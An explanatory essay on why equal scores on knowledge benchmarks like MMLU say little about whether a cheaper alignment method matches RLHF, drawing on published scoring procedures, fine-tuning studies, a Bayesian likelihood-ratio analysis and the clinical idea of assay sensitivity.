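# Knowledge benchmarks as evidence about alignment methods

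## What knowledge benchmarks ask and how fine-tuned models are scored on them

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that tests how much factual or academic knowledge a language model has. The best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam that runs from elementary mathematics to professional law. Developers report MMLU scores for nearly every model they release. Papers that propose an inexpensive way to align a model often report them too, to show that a model trained with the new method scores about the same as one trained with the standard, more expensive method. This result is usually called parity. The value of parity as evidence about the method depends on what the two models already shared before that training and on which part of a model's behaviour the test measures.

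### From base model to assistant

Developers train a language model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain lists of questions too. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) traced the untruthful and unhelpful outputs of such models to this mismatch between predicting web text and doing what a user wants, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. The second phase, post-training, covers everything developers do to turn the base model into an assistant.

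Pretraining takes up most of the training time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. It reports that the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days of base-model training, most of it on 5.5 trillion tokens of text, and about nine days of post-training, including repeated runs to find good settings. The phases have also become less distinct than their definitions suggest. The Olmo team deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the later part of base training, so some base models have now seen a good deal of assistant-like text before post-training starts.

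Four methods of post-training matter for what follows.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good behaviour, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the SFT model and uses comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and fitted a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then adjusted the language model to earn higher rewards. In the usual notation, training maximises

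E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π_ref is the SFT model it started from. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. RLHF therefore contains, by construction, a force that holds the tuned model near its starting point.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective more directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the reward can be written as β · log(π/π_ref) plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt, where π is the optimal model and π_ref is the reference model. That quantity cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. This leaves an ordinary classification loss on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model and no need to generate text during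 training. DPO is therefore much simpler to run than PPO and needs much less compute.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics solution matches the known answer. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues introduced the method under that name in *Tülu 3* (2024). Within a year, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) described it as a leading way to improve models at mathematics and code.

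Developers often apply these methods in sequence. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Tülu 3 followed the same order, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and its developers published the model from each stage. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 was trained from the same base models with a different recipe, so it and Tülu 3 are sibling fine-tunes, the kind of models that parity claims usually compare.

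### What "aligned" covers

Ouyang and colleagues adopted an earlier definition of an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. For a chat assistant, this means following instructions, declining requests for seriously harmful help, stating what is true, admitting what it does not know, and not flattering users by endorsing whatever they already believe.

All of these are properties of a whole reply, so the InstructGPT team had contractors read complete outputs, say which they preferred, rate each from 1 to 7, and note whether it ignored an instruction, made up facts or gave harmful advice. Honesty was hard to measure because nobody could compare what the model wrote with what it "believed". The team measured truthfulness instead, using how often the model invented information and how it answered a set of questions called TruthfulQA. The contractors' judgments were also noisy.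 Two contractors from the training group agreed on which response was better about 73% of the time. A test with an answer key costs far less and avoids such disagreements, which partly explains its appeal to anyone developing a cheap method.

However, it covers a narrower range of uses. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of the requests in OpenAI's data at the time, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

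### What is in the tests

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembled MMLU from practice questions that students found freely available online, among them questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. It covers 57 subjects with at least 100 test questions each. The version now in general use has 14,042 test questions, the count that Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) give in *When Benchmarks are Targets*; the original paper put it at 14,079. Every question has four options. An invented one in the same style:

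> Which settlement ended the Thirty Years' War?
> (A) The Peace of Augsburg
> (B) The Treaty of Utrecht
> (C) The Peace of Westphalia
> (D) The Treaty of Versailles

The answer is C. Random guessing yields a score of 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based partly on real exam results and partly, as they acknowledged, on educated guesses.

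Two of MMLU's design decisions bear directly on parity between sibling fine-tunes. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" describes a test of the knowledge a model acquires during pretraining, the phase of training that sibling fine-tunes share. Models therefore get at most a handful of examples and no further training on the subjects. The paper also rejects having models write out answers, because generated text is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard metric.

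Four other tests regularly appear beside it:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems that take several steps and end in a number.
- ARC consists of 7,787 grade-school science questions, split into an easy set and a challenge set.
- HellaSwag presents a short description of an everyday scene and four possible continuations, of which one is sensible.
- WinoGrande presents a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it, where only common sense settles the choice.

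GSM8K is a reasoning benchmark, but papers tend to report it in the same table as knowledge benchmarks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, built a widely followed public leaderboard on these tests.

MMLU no longer separates good models well. Ettinger and colleagues compared ten open models, most with around 30 billion parameters, which is much smaller than the largest in existence. Five scored between 86.4% and 90.1%, and the best was level with the 2020 estimate for experts. Stronger models have even less room to improve, and some of that room isn't real because the answer key contains mistakes. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* cites those mistakes among its reasons for changing the leaderboard's tests in 2024.

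Harder successors to MMLU separate models' scores again. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question and puts more weight on reasoning. GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. The five models that score within four points of each other on MMLU range from 57.5% to 67.4% on GPQA. Lambert and colleagues used both successors as held-out tests, so they did not look at the scores while they were still making decisions about Tülu 3.

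### Scoring by the probabilities of the options

There are two main ways to get a score out of a model. The original MMLU procedure, which much evaluation software still follows, works like this:

1. The software assembles a prompt. It begins with a line naming the subject, continues with five worked examples that have their answers filled in, and ends with the test question, its four options and the word "Answer:".
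2. The model processes the prompt once. As Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*, the network computes an internal state for every position in the prompt, and its output comes from the state at the last one. That output is a list of probabilities, one for each token in the model's vocabulary, for what comes next.
3. The software picks four numbers out of that list, the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", and ignores the rest.
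4. It takes the letter with the highest of the four, compares it with the key and records a 1 or a 0. The average over all questions is the score.

In the question about the Thirty Years' War, the model scores a point if it gives "C" a probability of 0.20 and each of the other three letters less than 0.05. It would also score if "C" had a probability of only 0.02 and some other word had 0.70, as long as the other three letters had less than "C". Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* illustrates this with a biology question on which the model's most probable next word was "Zygote", which was not among the options. The correct letter still outranked the other three, so the answer counted as right. The worked examples are meant to make such cases less common by showing the model that a single letter should follow.

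The procedure ends before the model has written anything, so the score doesn't measure tone, refusals or candour. Suppose a fine-tuned model opens every reply with an apology and a refusal. Its most probable next token is "I" or "Sorry", but the software compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. If "C" still leads the other letters, the model gets the same mark as one that would have answered the question. The same is true of a model that would have followed its "C" with two paragraphs of praise for the question, or with a confident falsehood about the treaty. Post-training can still move the score, since it changes parameters that the four probabilities depend on, but it does so as a side effect and in no fixed relation to whether behaviour got better or worse.

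Alzahrani and colleagues call the method above symbol scoring and distinguish it from two variants that compare the probability of each option's full text, adjusted for length, instead of its letter. Hybrid scoring shows the model all the options together, while cloze scoring shows them one at a time. In both variants the software computes the probability of text taken from the test, so the model still doesn't write a reply.

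The prompt may hide some of the effect of post-training. In ordinary use, special markers separate the user's turn from the chat model's. Laubrock, reviewing earlier comparisons of base and chat models, reports evidence that much of what chat tuning adds is concentrated at those markers. The three versions of the MMLU prompt that Hugging Face printed side by side contain none of them. They give a chat model a half-finished exam paper, much as one would give a base model.

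### Scoring by generated text

GSM8K is not multiple choice, so the model has to write out an answer. The software gives it the problem, often after several worked solutions, and the model generates text until it stops or reaches a token limit. A program then finds the final answer in the output, usually with a simple text pattern, and checks whether it matches the key. MMLU can also be run this way. Lambert and colleagues had their models reason in writing before choosing an option, which suits models taught in post-training to work through a problem first.

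Here the model writes a full response, but the scoring program keeps only one letter or number. Rudeness or flattery in the rest doesn't affect the score. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the score doesn't distinguish it from ignorance. Style can also affect scores by accident. Hugging Face found that its GSM8K set-up cut off generation at a colon, which lowered the scores of wordy models. This is one of several scoring errors that can be mistaken for lost capability.

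The scoring procedure greatly affects a model's score. Hugging Face ran the same models through three implementations of MMLU: the original code; Stanford's HELM, which has the model generate a letter; and an early-2023 version of EleutherAI's evaluation harness, which compared the probabilities of the full answers.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
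| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

LLaMA leads by almost eight points under the original code and trails by about four under the harness, which its maintainers later changed to match the original. Developers have also prompted their models in non-standard ways, which Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) lists among the obstacles to comparing published scores. A claim of parity therefore requires testing both models with the same code and prompts, rather than copying a figure from another team's paper.

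A benchmark can drop the answer options and have a grader read the whole answer. Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen (2024) did this in *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, using the 7,784 MMLU questions they judged suitable for an open answer. GPT-4 graded the responses, and its verdicts agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 100. The researchers told it to grade responses "based ONLY on their factual accuracy" and to accept extra material that did not contradict the correct answer, so "The Peace of Westphalia" gets the same mark whether or not the response first compliments the user.

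## The case for using benchmark parity as evidence

Developers who report parity usually mean one of two things. The weak claim is that a new method did no damage in the areas the test covers, since after training the model can still answer the test questions it could answer before. Developers who make the strong claim use the score as a measure of the method itself. They argue that the method aligns models as well as RLHF or other preference training does because its models score as high or higher.

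A single paper can make both claims from the same scores. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned Mistral 7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, into a chat model without any human annotation. They used SFT on dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, then DPO on pairs of responses scored by GPT-4. They also ran four tests from Hugging Face's leaderboard, which they acknowledged don't directly measure how well a model converses. They made the weak claim when they said the scores would help to show whether fine-tuning had caused "regressions on the base model's reasoning and truthfulness capabilities". In their results, however, they credited DPO with improving academic performance, because Zephyr beat every other 7B chat model in their comparison. It scored 61.4% on MMLU, against 37.6% for MPT-Chat. But MPT-Chat came from a different base model, so much of that gap may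 have existed before any fine-tuning.

### Knowledge tests as a check for damage

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) made only the weak claim in *Conifer*. They wanted a model that could follow instructions with many conditions, such as a required format and a limit on the number of items. They had GPT-4 write such instructions and responses, arranged most of them from easy to hard, and ended up with about 13,600 conversations. They trained two copies of Mistral 7B with SFT, one on 53,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online and the other on those conversations plus the new ones. Adding the new conversations raised the score on IFEval, a test in which a program can check whether the model followed each instruction, from 43.4% to 50.8%.

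In an appendix, Sun and colleagues reported the leaderboard scores only to look for regressions, warning that the leaderboard's tests correlate less with a chat model's ability to follow instructions. The six scores average 59.7% without the new data and 59.6% with it, and MMLU fell by about half a point. Sun and colleagues concluded that the new data did not compromise performance on these tests. This is a fair reading of the average, but it leaves out the drop in TruthfulQA from 52.3% to 49.3%, while a gain on GSM8K offset most of the loss.

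In five papers from 2025 and 2026, researchers compared models' scores on knowledge tests before and after training and concluded that general capabilities had largely survived. The training methods had quite different aims. Çalık and Akkus (2025), in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, used DPO to make three chat models sound less formal. *Bioalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning meant to change models' disposition toward biological systems. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) describes training a vision-language model on threat-related images in an attempt to make it safer. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) and *ReSI* (2026) present safety training methods, each tried on four models.

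| Source | Change on the knowledge test (points) | Another change in the same evaluation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | MMLU −0.55 | TruthfulQA −2.99 |
| Çalık and Akkus | MMLU-Pro +0.03 to +1.24 | IFEval −3.01 to −9.29 |
| *Bioalignment* | MMLU −0.2 and +0.2 | ARC-Easy −2.4 and +1.3 |
| *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* | MMLU −0.39 | MMMU (questions with images) −0.45 |
| *Addition by Subtraction* | MMLU −3.15 to +0.69 | TruthfulQA +9.14 to +14.26 |
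| *ReSI* | MMLU-Pro −0.90 to +2.30 in three models, a larger loss in the fourth | IFEval −1.31 to −2.07 |

These teams differed on what counts as a small change. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* treats a fall of 0.39 points as normal for safety training and cites an earlier method, but that method's MMLU changes ranged from −0.08 to +1.79, which doesn't include a fall that large. *Bioalignment* puts the limit at 2.5 points. *Addition by Subtraction* calls its changes slight, even for the model that lost more than three points on MMLU. *ReSI* also compares single runs, so it is unclear how much its scores would vary across repeated runs.

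Even so, these results support the weak claim for academic knowledge. If training had erased much of what a model knew, its MMLU score would have dropped well below its starting point, towards the level of guessing, and no such drop occurred. The results are much weaker evidence about abilities that knowledge tests don't cover, and some of the same evaluations showed losses in those abilities.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports one such case. The method adds material to the pretraining data to improve the model's later alignment. The average over a set of benchmarks fell by two to four points, while MMLU hardly changed. Some models did worse on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The paper describes this as a minimal "safety tax" and suggests that the drop may have little to do with alignment. The developers of the original pretraining dataset had tuned it heavily on several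 of these benchmarks, so adding almost any other text might lower the scores.

Çalık and Akkus found a larger loss. They collected 2,000 votes on which of two replies sounded more human, and voters chose the newly tuned model about 90% of the time for two of the three pairs and 80% for the third, so training had changed the models' behaviour a great deal. On the knowledge tests, MMLU-Pro scores barely moved and GPQA scores moved by about a point at most. IFEval scores, however, fell by three points in one model and by more than nine in the other two, which means the models had become worse at following instructions, one part of alignment. The average over all six tests hid much of this decline, because it fell by only 0.2 to 1.2 points, a change that Çalık and Akkus called minimal.

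### Scores as proof that a method works

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, made the strong claim for a method called SPIN (self-play fine-tuning). SPIN needs no preference data. It starts from an SFT model and the dataset behind it, and works in rounds:

1. The current model writes its own responses to prompts from the dataset.
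2. The software pairs each response with the dataset's response to the same prompt. It treats the dataset's response as preferred and the model's own as rejected.
3. Training makes the preferred responses more probable relative to the rejected ones.
4. The updated model writes new responses, and the next round begins.

The loss for one pair is log(1 + exp(−d)), with

d = λ · log(π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) − λ · log(π(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x))

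where y is the dataset's response to prompt x, y′ is the model's own, π is the model in training, π_t is the model as it stood at the start of the round and λ is a constant. This has the same form as the DPO loss. The difference is where the pairs come from: in DPO a person or a stronger model has judged them, while SPIN assumes that the dataset's response is always better. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, training settles only when the model's responses follow the same distribution as the dataset's. They also pointed out the consequence, which is that the dataset puts a ceiling on what the model can achieve.

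The SPIN experiment started with an SFT version of Mistral 7B that Hugging Face had trained on about 200,000 dialogues, drew 50,000 prompts from those dialogues and ran four rounds of training. The result was compared with a model trained from the same SFT model with DPO, on about 62,000 preference pairs scored by GPT-4. Because both models had the same starting point, this comparison is much cleaner than one between chat models with different base models. SPIN's gains did not come merely from more time on the same data, since another epoch of ordinary SFT lowered the leaderboard average from 58.1% to 57.2%.

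| Test | SFT model (%) | DPO (%) | SPIN after four rounds (%) | SPIN's gain over SFT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 60.4 | 63.7 | 65.9 | +5.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.7 | 55.2 | 54.9 | +11.2 |
| WinoGrande | 74.2 | 72.6 | 73.7 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K | 26.8 | 33.4 | 39.0 | +12.2 |
| HellaSwag | 82.9 | 84.4 | 85.5 | +2.7 |
| MMLU | 60.9 | 58.5 | 60.0 | −0.9 |
| Average | 58.1 | 61.3 | 63.2 | +5.0 |

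SPIN averaged 60.8% after one round, close to DPO, and scored higher than DPO after two. Chen and colleagues concluded that their method could outperform DPO without the extra preference data.

GSM8K and TruthfulQA accounted for more than three quarters of SPIN's gain over the SFT model, and GSM8K alone accounted for half of its lead over DPO. MMLU contributed nothing to the gain over SFT, because the SFT model had the highest MMLU score of the three. The case for SPIN therefore rests mostly on grade-school mathematics and on a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Both tests measure real abilities, and truthfulness is part of alignment, but neither covers most of what developers use preference training for.

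One of the paper's follow-up experiments also counts against treating SPIN as a substitute for preference data. Chen and colleagues applied DPO, using the same 62,000 pairs, to the final SPIN model, which had already outscored DPO on average. The average rose by less than a point, but TruthfulQA rose by another five, so the preference data evidently still improved the model.

The methods seem to rank differently on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades replies in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. SPIN raised the SFT model's grade from 5.94 to 6.78 over three rounds. Tunstall and colleagues reported 7.34 for Zephyr, which they trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data. The grades come from separate evaluations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that DPO produced the better model for conversation.

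Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument with a broader set of tests in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*. They found that SPIN's loss stops guiding the model when the model's own response becomes identical to the dataset's, because the two terms of d cancel. Their variant also uses fixed responses from the initial model, so that training always has something to improve on. They reported that it performed comparably to or better than SFT while using 50,000 examples instead of the full 200,000. Their tests covered instruction following as well as mathematics, knowledge and common sense, so the comparison is more informative about an assistant than the six leaderboard tests alone. However, the comparison with SFT shows only that the method needs less data, not how it compares with RLHF.

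Researchers also use the scores to rank methods. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) applied DPO and three related methods (IPO, KTO and CPO) to the same SFT model that Chen and colleagues had used. The four resulting models scored between 59.1% and 59.9% on MMLU, against 60.9% for the SFT model, and the researchers concluded that SFT "remains superior" for this kind of task. They then skipped SFT and applied the four methods directly to the base model. All four MMLU scores went up, with DPO's the highest at 63.1%. But this DPO model, despite ranking first on MMLU, did poorly on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, as did the IPO model trained without SFT.

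### Why developers trust an answer key over a judge

The evidence against SPIN's lead and against this MMLU ranking comes from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the answers. A defender of knowledge benchmarks can reply that GPT-4's grades are less trustworthy than an answer key. A fixed test is also cheap to run, and every model answers the same questions. Its results are easy to reproduce if the developers publish their settings, as Chen and colleagues did by listing the number of worked examples and the scoring rule for each test.

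Judges, by contrast, have preferences that may have nothing to do with quality. Sun and colleagues noted that longer replies may score higher on MT-Bench and on AlpacaEval, which also uses a language model as judge. AlpacaEval's developers later introduced a correction for length. Human panels have problems too. Most of the voters in Çalık and Akkus's study were high-school students, generally not native English speakers, which the researchers listed as a limitation.

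The defenders' best evidence comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). At the time, several groups had fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs and announced that they nearly matched it. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues tested such claims by building their own imitation models. They tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT responses from shared conversations, a published corpus and Discord channels. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

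On benchmarks, however, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. This was true on MMLU, the coding test HumanEval, and Natural Questions, whose questions are about facts found in Wikipedia. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% on Natural Questions before training on the broad collection of ChatGPT conversations and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on more conversations didn't close the gap, but starting from a larger base model steadily improved the scores.

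Gudibande and colleagues attributed the disagreement to how well the models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. The share of replies in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers without expert knowledge or much time could easily miss the errors in such confident, well-organised answers. GPT-4 showed the same trends when used as a judge, so replacing people with a language model didn't solve the problem.

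The study therefore shows that judges can overlook a large difference in knowledge that a fixed test reveals. This result is about capability. The study tested whether small open models had caught up with a far more knowledgeable one, and a knowledge benchmark is the right way to test that. There was also a gap to detect, because ChatGPT had a stronger base model. Models fine-tuned from the same base start with the same knowledge, so equal scores may show only that neither fine-tuning method destroyed it.

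The study's results also suggest that knowledge tests cannot measure alignment. The imitation models followed instructions far better than their base models did. They also produced less toxic text as the amount of imitation data grew, because they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does. Their knowledge scores stayed flat or fell over the same training. A researcher who judged the training by those scores alone would have concluded that it did nothing useful. The crowd workers overestimated the models' accuracy, but they were right that the models had become better assistants.

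The study also shows that a benchmark score can rise because the training data resembles the benchmark's questions. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, starting from ten real ones. Training on these raised the larger LLaMA's score on that test from 20% to 27%. This is another reason to look at the component tests before crediting a method with a higher average.

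Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that ChatGPT might have been pretrained on some of the test questions, which would exaggerate the gap, and that they had tried only supervised learning on its outputs, not RLHF. They were still firm that fine-tuning could not make up for a weaker base model, but that if two groups had equally capable base models, either could easily copy the persona and behaviour of the other's model.

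## The case that equal scores mostly reflect the shared base model

Two models tuned from the same base model have identical parameters when post-training begins, so they would get the same score on every benchmark at that point. That match would not be evidence for either tuning method. If post-training then barely changes knowledge scores, the models will still score about the same at the end, whichever method produced the better assistant. This is an argument against only the strong claim.

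### Splitting a score into three parts

The argument is easiest to follow with the score written as a sum. For a model tuned with method A,

s_A = b + m_A + e_A

where s_A is the model's score, b is the score its base model gets on average with the same prompts and scoring rule, m_A is the average change that method A causes, and e_A is error. Error covers whatever would come out differently on another try, such as which questions the test's compilers happened to choose and the random seed of the training run. A sibling tuned with method B has the same b. Subtracting its score gives

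s_A − s_B = (m_A − m_B) + (e_A − e_B)

If two models share a base model, subtracting one score from the other cancels the base model's contribution and leaves only the difference between the two methods' effects on the score, m_A and m_B. If those effects are close, the scores will be close too, however much the models differ in honesty or helpfulness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model scores 60%, RLHF lowers this by 0.5 points, and a cheaper and much worse method lowers it by 0.7 points. The models would score 59.5% and 59.3%, which most readers would call equal.

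The equation is true by definition, because m_A is whatever the method adds to the base model's score. The factual claim is that m_A and m_B differ little, even if neither is small. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) illustrates this with models trained on different mixtures of opinions. Most of them scored below their base models on MMLU and WinoGrande, so post-training had an effect. But the scores changed little with the mixture, particularly on the six tests that compare the probabilities of answer options. A loss that all siblings share cancels when their scores are compared, just as b does. The researchers saw some larger differences on MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, mostly after SFT, but no consistent pattern. They also used only 2,000 MMLU questions, which by itself gives each score an error of about one point.

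A regression in *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a benchmark that tests grammar in many languages, comes close to estimating the equation from data. Across 42 models, size, model family, and whether the model was post-trained explained 94% of the variation in average accuracy. Post-training lowered accuracy by about 3.3 points on average. The regression did not include the post-training method, so differences between methods had to fall mostly within the remaining 6%. The 94% figure somewhat overstates the support for the argument, because the models varied widely in size, which leaves less of the variation for anything else to explain, and because a model's family partly reflects how its developer does post-training. The benchmark also tests grammar rather than academic knowledge.

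Alignment methods may have only small effects on knowledge test scores because the tests score facts, and alignment seems to leave most of the words that carry facts unchanged. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had chat models answer 1,000 instructions and checked how the corresponding base model ranked each token the chat model chose. In their main comparison, the base model ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that differed were mostly greetings, connecting words, disclaimers and refusals, while the words that carried facts were mostly the same.

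These percentages probably overstate how alike the models are. The base model predicted each token with the chat model's answer so far as context, which already steered it towards replying like an assistant. A few tokens can also matter a great deal, since one "Sorry" at the start can turn a reply into a refusal. These are reasons to doubt that post-training is trivial, but they don't support using MMLU to measure it.

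### What a method that does nothing would score

One way to check a parity claim is to ask how a method would have scored if it had left the base model unchanged, so that its m was zero. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) provides the figures for this check. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice questions from 28 exams or parts of exams, including the American law school admission test, Advanced Placement papers for high-school students, a medical self-assessment and three sommelier exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. A method that did nothing would therefore have scored within 0.3 percentage points of RLHF, close enough to be reported as matching it.

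The comparison was reasonably fair to the base model. Each prompt contained worked examples with explanations, and the model wrote an explanation before giving a letter as its answer, so even a model with no training as an assistant had a pattern to continue. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability comes mainly from pretraining and that RLHF does not significantly affect it. This is the weak claim, and the scores support it. They also show that nobody could have used an exam average of this kind to distinguish a good alignment method from no method.

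The base and RLHF models tie on average, but their scores on individual exams differ more. RLHF raised the score on 13 exams and lowered it on 15, with changes ranging from +13.4 points in AP Chemistry to −13.3 in AP Microeconomics. Much of this could be chance, because many of the exams are short. The microeconomics exam has 30 questions, so 13 points is a difference of four answers. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall from 77.9% to 74.7% on the medical self-assessment, which has 1,080 questions. Weighting every question equally, instead of every exam, changes the RLHF model's lead of 0.3 points to a deficit of about 0.2. The models tie under either weighting, but this doesn't prove that RLHF left every subject unaffected.

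RLHF did change GPT-4 in other ways. On TruthfulQA, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the RLHF model was much better, although OpenAI had not checked whether its post-training data contained questions from the test. Post-training also worsened calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. OpenAI measured this on MMLU questions, using the probabilities of the four answer letters. The MMLU score depends only on which letter has the highest probability, so a model can become badly overconfident without its score falling.

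On some tests, post-training usually lowers scores, so the starting model scores higher than the models trained from it. For example, the SFT model that Chen and colleagues started from beat both SPIN and DPO on MMLU. A developer who stopped at that SFT model and reported only MMLU could have claimed to outperform preference training without training the model further.

That example also shows that a method should be compared with the model it starts from, whether that is an SFT model or a base model. If it is a base model, the format of the test matters. OpenAI did not compare against the base model on free-response questions, because its prompts for them probably favoured a model that can follow instructions. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), people used a rubric to grade free-response answers about literature and language. The two base models ranked last among the 17 models tested, far below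 their own post-trained versions, because their answers rarely contained the analysis that the questions asked for. The size of the gap is uncertain because the prompts and output limits differed between base and post-trained models, but a method that left the base model unchanged would clearly not have achieved parity on this test.

Tests of behaviour should also include the base model with a decent prompt as a comparison. Lin and colleagues also built a prompt called URIAL, which consists of a system message and as few as three example exchanges in the style of a polite assistant, and used it with base models without changing their parameters. They tested the models on their own collection of 1,000 instructions and scored the replies for qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. The prompted base models matched or beat Mistral 7B's SFT version and the 70-billion-parameter Llama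 2 chat model, which had gone through SFT and RLHF. A new training method that equals RLHF on such a test may therefore have added very little to what the base model could already do.

### How much a tie should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule can quantify the argument. A reader starts with the odds of one hypothesis against a rival and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. The figures in the following example are invented.

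Suppose a reader considers it equally likely that a cheap method aligns models as well as RLHF and that it aligns them clearly worse. If the method is equally good, its models score the same as RLHF models on MMLU on average. If it is worse, they score 0.2 points lower on average. The error in the difference between two scores follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The researchers test one model of each kind and observe no difference. With δ for the expected gap and σ for the standard deviation,

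likelihood ratio = exp(δ² / 2σ²) = exp(0.04 / 0.5) ≈ 1.08

The odds move from 1 to 1.08, and the probability that the method is as good as RLHF moves from 50% to 52%.

Now suppose the researchers compare the same models on a behavioural test, such as how often a model corrects a user's false belief. The standard deviation is 3 points, six times that of MMLU, but a worse method scores 10 points lower on average. Observing no difference now gives a ratio of exp(100/18), or about 260. The behavioural test is far more informative despite its noise because the ratio depends on δ/σ, which is 0.4 for MMLU and 3.3 for the behavioural test.

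The same MMLU result supports the weak claim much more strongly. If the rival hypothesis is that the method erased knowledge and so lowers scores by two points on average, the ratio becomes exp(4/0.5), or about 3,000.

| Test | Rival hypothesis | Expected gap (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Likelihood ratio after a tie | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | The method aligns models worse | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 52% |
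| Behavioural test | The method aligns models worse | 10 | 3 | about 260 | 99.6% |
| MMLU | The method erases knowledge | 2 | 0.5 | about 3,000 | 99.97% |

More data of the same kind would help little. To get a ratio of 10 from an expected gap of 0.2 points, the standard deviation would have to fall below 0.1. If all the error came from the choice of questions, that would take about 400,000 questions, roughly 29 times as many as MMLU has. If the errors were independent, ties on ten benchmarks like MMLU would give a combined ratio of about 2.2 and a probability of 69%. But the errors wouldn't be independent if all ten tests were run on the same two models, because an unlucky training run could affect every score.

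The example uses two exact hypotheses where a proper analysis would use a range, but its main weakness is that the conclusion depends on the expected score gaps. Someone who believed that poor alignment lowers MMLU scores by two points could take the last row of the table as support for the strong claim. Settling that disagreement requires measuring how much the scores of better and worse aligned siblings differ in practice.

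### Assay sensitivity

Medical researchers faced the same problem long before AI developers did. Drug makers often test a new drug against an established one instead of a placebo, hoping to show that it works about as well. ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), a guideline for drug regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States, explains when such a result is evidence that the new drug works. Its central idea is assay sensitivity, which the US regulator, the FDA, defines in its edition as a trial's "ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". Without assay sensitivity, a finding of no difference shows very little, because two drugs will also look alike if neither worked in the trial.

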